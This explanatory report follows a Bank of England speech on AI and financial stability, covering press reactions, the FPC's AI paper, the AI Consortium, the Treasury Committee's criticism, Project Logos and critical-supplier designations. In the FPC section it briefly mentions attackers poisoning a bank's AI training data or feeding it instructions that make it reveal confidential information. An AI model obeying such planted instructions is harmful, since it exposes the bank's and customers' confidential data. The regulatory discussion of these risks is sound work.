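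Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, or kill switches, which shut trading down. These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A halt would interrupt a spiral of forced selling and give people time to find the fault. It would also block investors who need to sell for ordinary reasons, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. Breeden raised kill switches only as an idea for regulators to explore, along with building public policy goals into trading agents' objectives.

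She wanted authorities to treat simultaneous cyber disruption at several firms as more likely than before. She asked whether important firms should have completely separate back-up systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch. She also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services in an emergency, citing a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. Such requirements could still be technology-agnostic, since a bank needs to recover whether or not its attacker used AI.

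The speech also strengthened her case for preparing early. She said the length of the software tasks that the latest AI models could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, it would double nine times in the three years between the FPC's recommendation on critical suppliers and the final rules, growing about 500-fold. Progress on software tasks is only a rough guide to how quickly banks will adopt AI, but rules that take three years to write could easily arrive too late.

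### Has the PRA updated its model rules?

In April 2026, Breeden and Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, told ministers that they intended to build on SS1/23 that year, using examples of good practice from firms (Breeden and Woods, 2026). They said they were keeping the technology-agnostic approach under review, and that most participants in their recent discussions with banks and insurers had not yet seen a need for detailed AI-specific guidance or rules. The PRA had met 21 firms in October 2025 to discuss how SS1/23 applies to AI (PRA, 2025).

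The PRA amended SS1/23 on 23 April 2026, but according to its *LIAF01/26* (2026), the change only clarified that a bank doesn't have to meet the expectations before it gets permission to use its own capital models. As of early December 2026, the PRA does not appear to have added anything specific to AI.

Regulators have published more practical advice elsewhere. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), released in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, close to what respondents to the discussion paper had requested. In November the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England issued non-binding practices on AI and cyber risk, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to take supervisory and enforcement action over AI failings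 it has found at more than 200 firms. If it does so under existing rules, that will show that technology-agnostic regulation can be enforced against misuse of AI. But failings on that scale also suggest that many firms had not worked out what those rules required.

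## How was the speech received, and what came of it?

Journalists and lawyers mostly summarised the speech without judging it, but they led with different parts. The Financial Times published *Banks’ use of AI could be included in stress tests* (2024) on the day Breeden spoke. By the next day, the Azerbaijani news agency Report had made the claim more definite, writing in *Bank of England mulls inclusion of AI factor in financial stress tests* (2024) that the Bank was considering adding firms' use of AI to its annual stress tests.

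Breeden had been more tentative. She said regulators "could perhaps use stress tests" to study how banks' and other firms' AI trading models interact. She did not mention the annual tests. A question about AI in a test for banks would also leave out the hedge funds and other trading firms she wanted to include.

The specialist press chose other angles. Central Banking's *Three-quarters of UK financial firms use AI* led with AI adoption. Finadium's *BoE’s Breeden targets leveraged crowded trades for scrutiny as AI progresses* led with crowded trades and otherwise mostly repeated her own words. Its headline overstated her position, because she described the danger of such trades but announced no scrutiny of them. Global Relay's *BoE’s Sarah Breeden warns against AI complacency and announces new consortium* came closer to the news in the speech, since the consortium was one of only two new commitments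 she made.

Two of the law firms offered no opinion. A&O Shearman's *Bank of England Speech on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2024) is a neutral summary, but it mistakenly says that the industry should be alert to the possible need for system-wide measures, when Breeden had said that regulators should. Regulation Tomorrow, a Norton Rose Fulbright blog, covered the survey and the rules in detail but left out stress tests, the subject of the *Financial Times* headline.

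In *New winds blowing*, Slaughter and May concluded that a departure from technology-agnostic rules was "at the least, in contemplation". The firm noted that Breeden had echoed the view of the Bank, the PRA and the FCA in April 2024 that existing rules were well equipped to handle AI for the time being. But it pointed to the questions she had raised alongside that verdict, especially whether model providers should face direct requirements. It also thought she had hinted at guidance on the "reasonable steps" that managers should take.

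The argument about model providers is stronger, because a rule for companies that make AI models would single out a technology, while guidance on reasonable steps could cover any automated system and fit the existing approach. Slaughter and May called the Bank's approach "a wise one" and was not criticising Breeden.

None of this coverage disputed her argument. Criticism of the Bank's approach came later, when the FPC published its own paper on AI in April 2025 and GlobalCapital ran an article headlined *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*.

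### The FPC's assessment

That paper fulfilled the first of Breeden's two promises. The FPC published it on 9 April 2025 and cited her speech on how the features that make AI useful can also make it risky. The Bank of England listed four areas that the committee would focus on:

- banks' and insurers' use of AI in core financial decisions, such as whom to lend to
- the use of AI in financial markets
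- the risk of disruption at companies that supply AI services
- changes in the threat from cyber-attacks

Breeden had raised all four, but the FPC added some detail. For example, it noted that attackers could target a bank's own AI by tampering with its training data or by feeding it instructions that make it reveal confidential information.

The FPC also described an indirect risk that Breeden had not discussed. AI could ruin the business of a company that has borrowed from a bank, and the bank would lose money even if it used no AI. Signs of this appeared in markets a year later. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that fear of disruption by AI had contributed to sell-offs in software shares and to worries about private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-banks.

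The FPC planned to monitor the four areas using the AI survey, the new consortium, conversations with traders and investors, supervisors' knowledge of individual firms, and regulatory and commercial data. If the risks grew, it might add reports of AI-related incidents, closer reviews of particular uses such as lending, and exercises covering the whole financial system. It acknowledged that AI is hard to monitor because firms use it inside their own processes, so problems may not show up in market prices or the usual measures of a firm's health.

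The plan had two weaknesses. The survey runs only every two years, yet it is the only source on the list that regularly collects answers to the same questions about AI from a large number of firms. The next results came 18 months after the FPC's paper. The FPC also did not say what would make it act. It could have named a trigger, such as a certain share of trading firms letting AI place orders without approval. Without one, outsiders cannot easily judge whether regulators are being patient or slow.

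### The AI Consortium

Breeden's second promise was the AI consortium, which the Bank and the FCA launched on 2 May 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium* (2025). Its members formed four workshops, and *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records that all four had nearly finished their analysis by June 2026.

One workshop took up Breeden's question about what explainability should mean for generative AI. Its members wanted to define it by outcomes, namely whether people can understand how a decision came about and whether the system is behaving as intended. They recommended checking whole systems as well as single models, because most applications combine components that can change independently. They said banks often class generative AI as high-risk under SS1/23, the PRA's principles on model risk, and that this makes it hard to match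 the checks to the danger. They suggested taking safeguards into account. Regulators have reason to examine this suggestion carefully, because banks would benefit from lighter checks.

A second workshop studied how AI could spread trouble between firms. Participants said this could happen quickly, when a supplier's outage affects many firms within minutes, or slowly, when many firms make similar errors that become visible only if someone compares them.

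As an example of the slow form, suppose that 20 lenders use the same credit model, which predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, but at each lender 2.5% do. Each lender might put this down to bad luck. But if the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 20 underestimating defaults would be about one in a million. A regulator that saw all the results would suspect a common cause. It would then have to rule out a recession, perhaps by looking at lenders that used other models.

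The third workshop considered dependence on a few suppliers. Its members found few alternatives for AI models and computing power, but they relied on a survey of their own professional network, which is weak evidence about the whole industry. The fourth dealt with "edge cases", uses of AI so new that ordinary controls do not readily apply. It proposed that firms work out the type of failure, identify the signals that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence they need to diagnose it, and contain it with controls prepared in advance.

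Of the 20 members at the June meeting, 11 came from banks, building societies or insurers. Two others came from Amazon Web Services and Bloomberg, which the Treasury has since brought under direct oversight as critical suppliers. These members know how firms use AI, but many of their employers have a stake in how strict the rules are. Members do not speak for their employers, and their conclusions do not commit the Bank or the FCA to any policy. The co-chairs, including Breeden, said a final publication would follow later in 2026. It does not appear to have come out by early December.

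### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The strongest criticism of the approach Breeden had defended came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said, "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" (*Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*, a Reuters report in BusinessWorld).

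The MPs had received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Their best evidence was the authorities' inaction. The Bank and the FCA ran no AI-specific stress tests for cyber-attacks or market shocks. The Treasury had not designated any critical third parties, although the regime had existed for more than a year. The regulators had also told the MPs that they were reacting to the effects of AI as they occurred.

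The evidence of danger to the financial system was more speculative. Witnesses warned that AI traders might herd and that UK finance relied too heavily on a few American technology companies. Much of the other evidence concerned consumers, whom Breeden had hardly discussed. It covered unexplained credit decisions, products tailored in ways that exclude disadvantaged people, fraud, and unregulated financial advice from chatbots.

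The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It set the same deadline for the FCA to explain how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers. This guidance would clarify existing rules, so the committee was criticising the authorities for moving slowly more than for their technology-agnostic approach. The FCA has since published examples of good and poor practice, which partly meet the request.

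### Breeden's reply

Breeden rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee published it on 16 April, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) led with the tests that the letter described. Breeden listed the Bank's work since 2022, much of it consultation and monitoring. The more practical items came from the AI taskforce of an industry group that the Bank co-chairs. The taskforce had written a model for dividing security duties between AI suppliers and financial firms, and two severe cyber-attack scenarios that firms could use in their own tests.

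Breeden agreed with the committee that stress testing would be valuable, and cited her 2024 speech in a footnote. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, and working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of the financial sector. It was also working with other countries' authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when they might herd and make a crisis worse.

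The MPs had asked for tests that would make firms readier for market shocks driven by AI, and none of this quite matches that request. The cyber and operational tests deal with a different kind of shock, and the scenario analysis was meant to guide the Bank's own thinking and feed into later stress tests. The scenario analysis also covered a different risk from the one in the speech. The FPC had become concerned that a sharp fall in AI-related asset prices could hurt the UK, particularly as borrowing funded more of the spending on AI. Only the simulations directly pursued Breeden's 2024 idea about trading models.

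Breeden also cited support from the industry. In late 2025 the Bank held three roundtables, one each for global banks, for smaller and UK-focused banks, and for insurers. The firms supported the PRA's framework but thought risk management would have to develop as AI became more complex. Most had not yet seen a need for detailed AI-specific rules, as Breeden and Woods told ministers that month.

This agrees with what firms told the regulators in 2022, but it does little to answer the committee. The roundtables were meant to find out what was holding back firms' adoption of AI, and a discussion of obstacles is more likely to produce complaints about too many rules than about too few. Firms are well placed to say whether a rule is workable, but less able to judge a danger that comes from all of them acting together.

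### Project Logos

The simulation work became more definite on 4 June 2026, when the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced *Project Logos* (2026). The BIS is running it with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank. The partners are building an artificial market in which some asset managers follow fixed rules and others are agents that run on large language models. They will compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to constraints over time.

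The managers with fixed rules provide a baseline. If bad news about a bond led 60% of them to sell, and 95% of the language-model agents sold in the same conditions, the difference would suggest that the models add to herding beyond what the news causes. The researchers could then change the agents' instructions or information and see whether the gap narrows.

Project Logos is narrower than the stress test Breeden suggested in 2024, which was meant for the models firms use for trading. It will study portfolio managers in an invented market, so it could reveal conditions that encourage herding, but not whether a particular firm's model is dangerous. The BIS listed the project as ongoing when it last updated the project's page, and does not appear to have published any results.

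### Suppliers and stress tests in late 2026

Since the committee's report, the Treasury has begun designating suppliers as critical third parties. It announced the first four designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect three days later. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the four as the UK or European businesses of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). It expects the total to remain small.

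The Treasury has therefore met the committee's deadline for the major cloud providers, but it has not designated any company whose main business is making AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models, but the regulators oversee only the services that are critical to finance, and the Treasury described the four companies as cloud providers. The MPs welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

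It is hard to say how much the committee's pressure mattered. Treasury officials were already gathering evidence for designations when Breeden replied in April, so the first four might have come in July anyway.

There has been less progress on stress tests. As of early December 2026, neither the Bank nor the FCA appears to have run the AI-specific test that the MPs requested. The closest equivalent is the work on cyber and operational tests that Breeden described in April, and she has shifted her own emphasis toward such tests. Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reports that in June she wanted supervisors to stress-test disruption at several firms at once, which would test whether banks can keep operating through an attack. Her 2024 proposal to test how trading models interact is still at the research stage.
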